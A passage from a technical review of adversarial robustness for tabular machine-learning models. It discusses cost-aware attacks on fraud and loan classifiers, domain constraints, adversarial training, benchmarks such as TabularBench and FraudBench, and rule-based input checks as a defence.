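Most attacks limit the distance between the original row and the altered one. According to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, 34 of 53 studies used a mathematical distance as an attack objective, and only one measured success by the money a bank lost. Distance is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. When categories are one-hot encoded, changing the type of device moves a row as far as changing the type of payment card. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso estimate that a fraudster can disguise the device for $0.10 but has to pay about $20 for a card on an illegal market.

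They replace the distance limit with a budget. The cost of turning row x into row x′ is the sum of the costs of changing each column:

c(x, x′) = c₁(x₁, x₁′) + … + cₙ(xₙ, xₙ′) ≤ ε.

Raising a value can cost more than lowering it, which a distance can't express. They also take account of the gain g from a successful attack, such as the amount of a stolen payment. The attacker proceeds only if the profit reaches some margin τ:

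g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ.

If the attacker can't change the gain, this sets a separate budget of g(x) − τ for each row.

Suppose a model stops flagging a stolen payment only if the fraudster changes both the card type, which costs $20, and the email domain, which costs $0.20, for a total of $20.20.

| Payment | Profit | Within a fixed budget of $30? | Profit of at least $50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | −$5.20 | yes | no |
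| $60 | $39.80 | yes | no |
| $200 | $179.80 | yes | yes |

Under a fixed budget of $30, the first payment counts as a threat even though the fraudster would lose money on it. A budget of $10 would exclude all three payments, including the one worth the most.

Some costs are not simple prices. For a fraudster who pays to share a stranger's credit, Kireev and colleagues assume that each deal costs $10,000 and moves the credit score halfway to the maximum of 1, so going from x to x′ costs

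$10,000 × log₂((1 − x)/(1 − x′)).

Going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs $10,000, and so does going from 0.9 to 0.95. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 costs about $23,200, but that figure includes about a third of a deal, and deals can only be bought whole.

Their greedy attack changes one column at a time, always picking the change that moves the model's score furthest per dollar. They tested it on three datasets, covering Twitter bots, card payments and home loans. On the card payments, the average profit per successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model. Against the most profitable target, a neural network, the attack succeeded on nearly every test payment, at costs averaging only 3% above the minimum.

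The researchers compared each model with one that ignored every column the attacker could change. This attacker can't fool such a model. On the Twitter data, it was almost as accurate as the original (77.3% against 77.5%), so there was little reason to use any other model. On the payments data, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5%, and on the home loan data from 68.0% to 55.6%, where guessing gives about 50%.

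For those two datasets, they trained models on altered rows. Training with a fixed budget worked if the attacker spent no more than the defender had assumed. It worked less well against attackers who cared about profit. On the home loans, it barely helped, and one setting increased the attacker's profit. Training with a separate budget for each row protected models against both kinds of attacker.

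Costs don't replace domain constraints, however. Kireev and colleagues treat the changeable columns as independent, which can produce impossible rows. In the home-loan data, three yes/no columns compare an applicant's registered region, region of residence and region of work, one pair per column, with "yes" meaning that the two differ. A row can't have exactly one "yes", because if two of the pairs match, so does the third. The attack can change each column separately for $100, so turning one of three "no" answers into "yes" creates a combination that no applicant could have.

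They also disagree with Pierazzi and colleagues that an attack must preserve the original's meaning. They don't require the correct label to stay the same, because a fraudster who reaches the goal within budget is a threat either way. This makes sense for stolen payments, but a loan applicant who really earns more may also be more likely to repay, and then the model is right to change its decision. A cost model that doesn't separate real changes from forged ones will count some correct approvals as attacks.

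### Training on examples that could not exist

Kireev and colleagues relaxed their own constraints to make training fast enough, so the training rows could contain fractions of a category, but the models still became harder to attack. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) studied whether training on unrealistic examples protects against realistic attacks. If it does, defenders can save a lot of computing. PGD took 0.002 seconds to alter a row that describes a Windows program, while an attack that altered the program itself took 45 seconds.

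They used seven datasets in three areas where realistic attacks already existed:

- For text (three datasets), the realistic attack TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "faintly executed comedy". The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, changes letters, as in "pKorly".
- For botnet traffic (three datasets), the realistic attack FENCE changes one feature and then updates the features tied to it, such as total bytes when the number of packets changes. The unrealistic attack was PGD, and none of its rows satisfied the known constraints.
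- For Windows malware (one dataset), the realistic attack AIMED edits the program file and runs the result in an isolated computer to check that it still works. The unrealistic attacks were PGD and two versions of MOEVA, the evolutionary search, one with domain constraints and one without.

The table shows percentage accuracy under the realistic attack for the original model and after each kind of training. In the malware row, the unrealistic attack is PGD.

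| Dataset | Original model | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Text: offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Text: news | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet: Neris | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

Training on unrealistic examples gave partial protection for text, full protection for botnets and almost none for malware. Training on letter changes for four times as long still didn't match TextFooler's results, and raising the number of altered malware rows from 1,500 to 6,000 left accuracy flat.

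The malware result is the strongest evidence for judging inputs by feasibility. Training on working programs raised accuracy by 19 points. Training on rows from the constrained version of MOEVA, all of which satisfied the written rules, left accuracy at 75.8%, slightly below the original model. The unconstrained version gave 75.4%, so satisfying the rules made almost no difference.

Part of that gain may come from testing the model against the same attack that supplied its training examples. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested a second realistic attack only for text. There, training on TextFooler also protected against the other synonym attack, for example raising accuracy on the tweets from 18.5% to 45.0%.

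The perfect botnet scores also need some caution. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured performance without attacks by ROC AUC, which shows how well a model ranks botnet traffic above normal traffic. Guessing would score 50%, and the original model scored only 63.5% on Rbot. ROC AUC doesn't depend on the model's alarm threshold, so it can't show whether the trained models resist attacks partly by flagging more normal traffic.

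To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues measured whether two attacks moved an example in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.89 to 0.92 for text and 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets, but only 0.39 for malware. They also divided how far each attack moved an example by the distance to the nearest real example of the attacker's target class. For malware, this ratio was 0.02 for PGD and 42 for AIMED, so AIMED, the realistic attack, moved examples about two thousand times as far.

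The two attacks on botnet detectors also relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which web servers use for encrypted traffic. A model that learns not to rely on this feature resists both attacks. In the malware data, MOEVA mostly changed columns that record how often each byte value occurs, while AIMED also changed hundreds of others, many of which record the system functions a program imports.

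This explanation fits malware well but doesn't fully account for the different results on text and botnets. The realistic and unrealistic text attacks moved examples in similar directions and by similar distances, yet the unrealistic examples gave only partial protection. On two of the botnet datasets, FENCE moved examples about four times as far as PGD, yet PGD's examples gave full protection. For text, Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that changing letters produced examples in a few tight clusters, while substituting synonyms spread them more widely. With only three areas studied, it is hard to know which of these properties matters most.

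The way the models were trained may matter too. Dyrmishi and colleagues generated new PGD examples throughout training for botnets, but for malware they generated examples once, added them to the data and retrained. The malware model was a random forest, which has no useful gradients, so they had to produce its PGD examples with a separate neural network. Jin and Apostolaki found a similar difference on a single task, identifying the app behind mobile traffic. Replacing training rows with PGD examples throughout training made models more robust but less accurate. Adding PGD examples to the data afterwards didn't help, while adding realisable ones made the models more robust and kept them accurate.

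Unrealistic examples can therefore be worth trying, and Flood and colleagues' specification-based training also improved detection with artificial flows. A developer still needs some realistic attacks to test whether the protection works against them.

### What feature-level methods still offer

Realistic attacks take a lot of work to build, and each works on only one kind of object. A tool that edits Windows programs, for example, can't edit loan applications. Dyrmishi and colleagues found realistic attacks in only a few areas, and public code in even fewer. Constraints also have to be written for each table, but the same solver or search method can enforce them on loan, patient and traffic data.

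A list of edits can also make the search too narrow. AIMED never makes a program import additional shared libraries, although an attacker could, so a model that resists AIMED may still fail against an attacker who adds these imports.

Problem-space methods rarely provide guarantees, because they test only the edits they try. Jin and Apostolaki say that their method gives no theoretical guarantee, and their attack still succeeded on some traffic after training. A feature-level proof can cover real objects without anyone having to build them. Pierazzi and colleagues' first result is that if no allowed row fools the model, no object can either, provided that the feature constraints don't exclude any row the attacker could produce.

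An attacker can easily move a row outside the range of a robustness proof that covers only a small distance around it. Jin and Apostolaki object to BARS, which estimates how far a row can safely move, because injecting one dummy packet can change the features by more than the distance BARS certifies. A proof over wide feature ranges avoids this problem, but it also has to hold for changes that no attacker could make.

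Cost estimates raise a similar problem. Kireev and colleagues took some of their prices from illegal markets at the time of writing, and they say the main limitation of their defences is that costs, budgets and gains must be estimated correctly. If the price of a stolen card fell from $20 to $5, an attacker would make $9.80 on the $15 payment in the example above instead of losing $5.20. A model trained with the old price might have no protection against that attack.

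The defender can use a low estimate of attackers' costs instead of exact prices, because a model that resists attackers at those costs also resists attackers who have to pay more. But a lower estimate puts more changes within the attacker's budget, so the model has to resist more attacks that nobody would carry out. If the defender sets every cost to zero, the budget excludes nothing, and only the feature ranges and any other domain constraints limit what the attacker can change.

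## Do domain constraints make a model harder to fool?

Domain constraints limit which inputs an attacker can use, but they don't change the model. An attacker without constraints could already use every valid row that fools the model, so adding constraints can remove successful attacks but can't create new ones. Researchers disagree about how many attacks still succeed under the constraints.

Constraints rule out some adversarial examples and make the others harder to find. High robust accuracy may therefore mean that the constraints protect the model or that the attack searched poorly, and we can't tell which from an attack alone.

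### How often ordinary attacks break the rules

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, ran five attacks on three kinds of model without enforcing domain constraints. One attack, DeepFool, searches for the smallest change that moves a row across the model's decision boundary. It altered 6,513 rows when used against a neural network trained on the American census data, changing race in 648 of them (10%), sex in 345 (5%) and marital status in 1,096 (17%). It changed none of these three features when used against a linear support vector classifier.

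The other three attacks on the census data never changed these columns, although none of them enforced immutability. Two of them, PGD and its one-step version FGSM, could move each column by at most 0.3. The active column in a one-hot group can then fall from 1 to 0.7 and another can rise from 0 to 0.3, so the original category still has the highest value.

DeepFool also broke relations between columns. In criminal justice data, it changed an 80-year-old with no prior offences into an 18-year-old with 38, but left the age category at "Greater than 45". In another row it did update the category, which He and colleagues attribute to coincidence. That row still describes an 18-year-old with 38 prior offences, which is hard to believe even though each value is within its range.

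The medical limits used by He and colleagues show how hard it is to call a row impossible. In the diabetes data, LowProFool, an attack designed for tables, lowered one patient's insulin from 45 to 2.65 and raised the body mass index from 29.7 to 67.1. He and colleagues call the new index unrealistic, but 67.1 is the highest value in the public dataset, so a real patient had it. Their range for insulin, 16 to 166, is the recommended one, and a diabetes model has to work for patients outside it.

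*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* compares constrained and unconstrained attacks on one intrusion detector, using 1,000 rows. The attacks are black-box, meaning they use only the model's outputs. The table shows how many predictions each attack changed.

| Attack | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 81.8% | 42.9% |
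| A2PM, designed for tables | not applicable | 89.2% |

Constraints protect the model less than the first two attacks suggest. The constrained versions of these attacks run as usual and enforce the rules only at the end, by rounding values that must be whole numbers and keeping one category per group, which can undo the wrong prediction. A2PM works with legal categories from the start. It changed more predictions than either unconstrained attack, and took 0.17 seconds, while HopSkipJumpAttack took over three minutes. The drop from 81.8% to 42.9% is therefore largely due to the attack ignoring the constraints while it searches.

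The paper also gives the detector a robustness score from 0 to 100, which discounts unrealistic rows. In the worst case, the detector scores 73 under unconstrained attacks alone and 13 under the constrained attacks and A2PM, so a tester who used only unconstrained attacks would have called it robust. However, the detector reads only four features, and the validity check covers only one-hot groups.

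### What published attacks enforce

Few studies test a model against all the rules that would apply in practice. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* counted the constraints in 53 studies that propose attacks:

| Constraint | Studies that enforce it |
|---|---|
| Ranges, types and category encoding | 38 |
| Immutable features | 33 |
| Relations between features | 28 |
| All three | 13 |

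Fourteen studies used relations written by hand and five used relations extracted automatically, including one that used both. Another thirteen used implicit methods, mostly generative models meant to learn the relations from the data, though the outputs of such models often violate them.

These differences make published success rates hard to compare. An attack that enforces only ranges may succeed more often than one that enforces every constraint, even if its search method is worse. Benchmarks address this by keeping the data, rules and attack the same.

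### A benchmark of 200 models

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy tested more than 200 neural networks with CAA, the attack that combines gradient steps with evolutionary search. They used the four datasets from their earlier tests, a fifth on malware, and the same five types of network. They trained each type with and without adversarial examples, and with and without artificial rows from several generators.

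Networks with similar accuracy on ordinary inputs often differed greatly in accuracy under attack. After standard training, robustness to unconstrained attacks was unrelated to robustness to attacks that obey the domain constraints, so a developer can't use an unconstrained attack to choose between models.

Simonetto and colleagues add that testers who ignore domain constraints overestimate robustness. This is probably because the benchmark counts invalid rows as failed attacks, so an attack that ignores the rules makes the model look safe. The finding is therefore compatible with the earlier point that an attacker without rules has more options. If a tester counts invalid rows as successes instead, the same attack makes the model look less robust than it is. Counting them as failures is fair only if the deployed system rejects such rows.

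The benchmark also shows that some of the gains from adversarial training come with more false alarms, which robust accuracy doesn't measure. Readers can calculate the false alarm rate from the full results, because these include accuracy on both classes and half the pages are legitimate.

| Phishing model | Robust accuracy, before → after adversarial training | Legitimate pages flagged, before → after |
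|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 11.0% → 91.8% | 5% → 59% |
| STG | 58.0% → 90.0% | 9% → 22% |
| VIME | 49.5% → 69.8% | 7% → 8% |
| RLN | 10.8% → 56.2% | 6% → 9% |

TabNet became robust largely by calling most pages phishing. RLN's gain is smaller but much more useful.

Adding artificial training rows to adversarial training improved robustness in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and network type. The simplest method of generating the rows, Cutmix, was the best in seven. It takes two rows of the same class and mixes half of their features at random. Because it doesn't keep related columns together, it could produce a borrower with eight open accounts but only six accounts in total. Unless a later step repairs such rows, some of the most useful training rows may describe borrowers who couldn't exist.

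### How the test protocol changes the result

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, kept the model, data and size of the changes the same and varied only how the attack handled the rules. They attacked a neural network with CAPGD, the gradient half of CAA, and compared three versions:

- The attack ignores the rules, and a filter discards invalid rows afterwards.
- The attack repairs the row after every step, for example by recalculating the loan instalment.
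- The attack repairs the row and also leaves immutable columns alone.

The table shows how many valid rows changed the model's prediction, averaged over three runs.

| Data | Filter afterwards | Repair at every step | Repair with immutable columns fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments (Sparkov) | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

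For the loans, filtering out invalid inputs makes the model look almost perfectly safe, because nearly every change that ignores the constraints breaks the instalment formula. An attack can avoid breaking the formula by recalculating the instalment.

The count rose from 2,071 to 2,832 when the attack had to leave the credit records unchanged, because fewer of its rows were invalid. Both versions changed about 2,830 predictions, but the repair step for loans corrects only the instalment. When the attack could alter every column, about a quarter of the rows that changed a prediction broke some other rule. The less restricted attacker had more options, including all 2,832 valid rows, so its lower count reflects a weaker search.

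Zeng and colleagues also measured how well the model ranked bad loans above good ones, with higher scores being better. The score fell from 0.308 without an attack to 0.105 under the unconstrained attack. It fell to the same 0.105 when the attack obeyed the rules and left immutable columns unchanged, so by this measure the constraints gave the loan model no protection.

The result was the opposite for the online payments. The ranking score fell from 0.433 to 0.075 under the unconstrained attack, but only to 0.412 when the attack could not change immutable columns. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model relied mostly on columns a fraudster can't edit, such as the platform's internal risk features. Immutability can therefore protect a model even where the rules about valid rows offer little protection. However, the test used only ten gradient steps and no evolutionary search, so a stronger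 attack might find more than 4.3 successful rows.

The small counts for card payments need similar caution. No column could change by more than 0.1, so the repair always restored the original category. An attacker who could change the category of a purchase might do much better.

Filtering can also change which model looks best. Under another black-box attack on the online payments data, the neural network had the highest ranking score of three models before filtering and the lowest after it. Its filtered score was 0.432, almost the same as its score of 0.433 without an attack. The filter had removed most of the altered rows, so the order of the models after filtering mainly reflected their performance without an attack.

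### Models pretrained on many tables

Tabular foundation models learn from many artificial tables before they see the user's data. To make a prediction, they read a sample of labelled rows, called the context, along with the new row, and need no further training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tested two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, alongside older models. The table shows percentage accuracy on the class that matters most, before and after CAA.

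| Model | Credit | Phishing | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |

Every successful attack in the table satisfied the written rules. Pretraining didn't help, and neither did the use of trees, which many banks prefer.

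An attacker may not need access to the model. Loans altered to fool VIME, an ordinary neural network, cut TabPFNv2's accuracy to 9.9%, almost as low as a direct attack did.

Accuracy again depended heavily on the choice of attack. On the phishing data, TabICL kept 82.9% accuracy under CAPGD alone but only 20.2% under CAA. Increasing the evolutionary search from 50 to 200 rounds more than halved the accuracy of both foundation models.

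The same problem affects defences. The researchers replaced rows in the context with adversarial versions and left the model's weights unchanged. With rows from CAPGD, TabPFNv2 scored 94.7% on phishing pages under CAPGD but only 25.9% under CAA. With rows from CAA, it scored 69.4% under CAA. On the credit data, using rows from CAA raised accuracy under CAA from 9.0% to 41.2%, with little effect on ordinary performance.

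### Rejecting rows that break a rule

A system can also use the constraints as a defence, by checking each row before passing it to the model. *TabularBench* (Simonetto et al.) describes a system that quarantines any row that breaks a rule and returns a rejection.

The loan results from *FraudBench* suggest that a perfect checker would cut the number of successful rows from about 2,830 to fewer than four when the attacker ignores the rules. It would stop none of the 2,832 successful rows from an attacker who knows the rules and leaves immutable columns alone. The check uses few resources and is worth having, but it mostly defends against attackers who ignore the rules.

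A constraint's usefulness also depends on where the attacker intervenes. If software computes some columns from the loan file, an attacker who alters the file will never trigger a correct check on those columns. The check can catch someone who writes values directly into the row or gives inconsistent answers on a form.

The same limit applies to constraint augmentation, which *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* describes as the only defence it surveys that was designed specifically for tables. The defender adds yes/no columns that depend on existing ones. For example, a new column might be 1 if exactly one of income and loan amount is above average. An attacker who raises the income past the average without updating the new column breaks the rule. But an attacker who knows the rule can update the column too, and if software computes the column from the loan file,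 it will update automatically.

Keeping the rules secret helps for a while. But if the system tells applicants that it has rejected a row as invalid, an attacker can work out the rules by changing one field at a time. Counting rejections per account could reveal this probing.

*FraudBench* tests a defence called input validation, which pulls numbers more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit but doesn't check any rules. The attack moves values by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so the limit rarely affects its changes. The defence made no difference on the loan data and lowered the ranking score on both payment datasets.

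The main drawback of a rule check is that it can reject genuine cases. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 genuine applications and 50 fraudulent ones that break a rule. If the rules reject 1% of genuine applicants, the lender quarantines 1,000 of them to catch the 50. The learned rules that *CaFA* chose for its bank data reject 11.7% of real clients. At that rate, the lender would quarantine 11,700 genuine applicants.

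These errors affect unusual people, such as a married student of 40, who may already get worse predictions because the training data contain few people like them. Rules that are true by definition are much safer. A genuine applicant breaks the rule on open and total accounts only if someone has entered a number wrongly. Quarantining the record can then help, if a person corrects it. In a hospital, the delay may do harm, so a warning may be better than a rejection.

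Before using a rule, a lender can run it on recent genuine applications and review the ones it rejects. If most of these contain typing errors, the rule is worth keeping, but the lender should not use it to make automatic decisions if it mostly rejects unusual people.

### Are constrained domains naturally robust?

The claim that constraints make models robust is based largely on work by Sheatsley and colleagues, who found that up to 82% of the rows PGD produced broke the rules they had learned, and that repairing the rows restored up to 34 points of accuracy. Later attacks have weakened the claim considerably. CAA fooled many models while obeying expert rules, and CaFA did the same with rules learned by Sheatsley and colleagues' algorithm. The results for boosted trees, foundation models and the intrusion detector also weaken the claim.

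A long list of rules is no guarantee either. Despite 360 relational constraints, three of the five botnet networks fell to the evolutionary search.

The other two botnet networks, TabTransformer and STG, withstood even the longest search. In *TabularBench*, all five malware networks kept at least 93% accuracy under CAA, even without adversarial training. The malware data have only seven constraints, but each one involves most of the 24,222 features.

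The malware result may be largely due to the difficulty of the search. Attacking 1,000 files took 16 to 67 minutes, compared with less than a minute and a half for loans. Simonetto and colleagues recommend the malware dataset as a test for future attacks. CAA also makes only small changes to the features, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues' attack on working programs changed them much more.

Domain constraints don't make models robust in general. They can protect a model that relies on columns the attacker can't change. They may also protect the botnet and malware detection networks, but failed attacks can't prove that they do.

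### What exact verification would settle

A verifier could separate the effect of the rules from the effect of a weak search. For each row that the model classifies correctly, the user fixes the immutable columns, applies the rules and a limit on the size of the change, and uses the verifier to check whether any row that meets these constraints changes the decision. The user then repeats the check with only the feature ranges and the same size limit.

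Suppose a developer does this for 1,000 rows and gets these results:

| Test | Rows fooled | Rows proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without constraints | 690 | – | 310 |
| Attack with constraints | 400 | – | 600 |
| Verifier without constraints | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| Verifier with constraints | 550 | 430 | 20 |

The verifier shows that constraints protect only 130 to 150 rows, whereas the developer would conclude from the attacks alone that they protect 290. At least 150 of the rows that survived the constrained attack have a valid counterexample that the search missed.

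This would add little for models that attacks already fool on almost every row. It would be most useful for the botnet data, where some networks still withstand the attacks and most of the relational constraints are linear, so a MILP solver can enforce them directly. *TabularBench* limits changes by L2 distance, which linear inequalities can't express exactly. The developer would have to use a solver that accepts quadratic constraints or rerun the attacks with a separate limit for each column.

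The networks in the benchmark may be too large or complex for exact verification, but the developer could train a small ReLU network or tree ensemble on the same table and verify that instead. If the verifier found valid counterexamples for rows where 1,000 rounds of search had found none, the attack was too weak. If it proved most rows safe with the rules but not without them, the rules protect that model. Neither result would necessarily apply to TabTransformer or STG, but the second would show that written constraints can protect an accurate model on this table.
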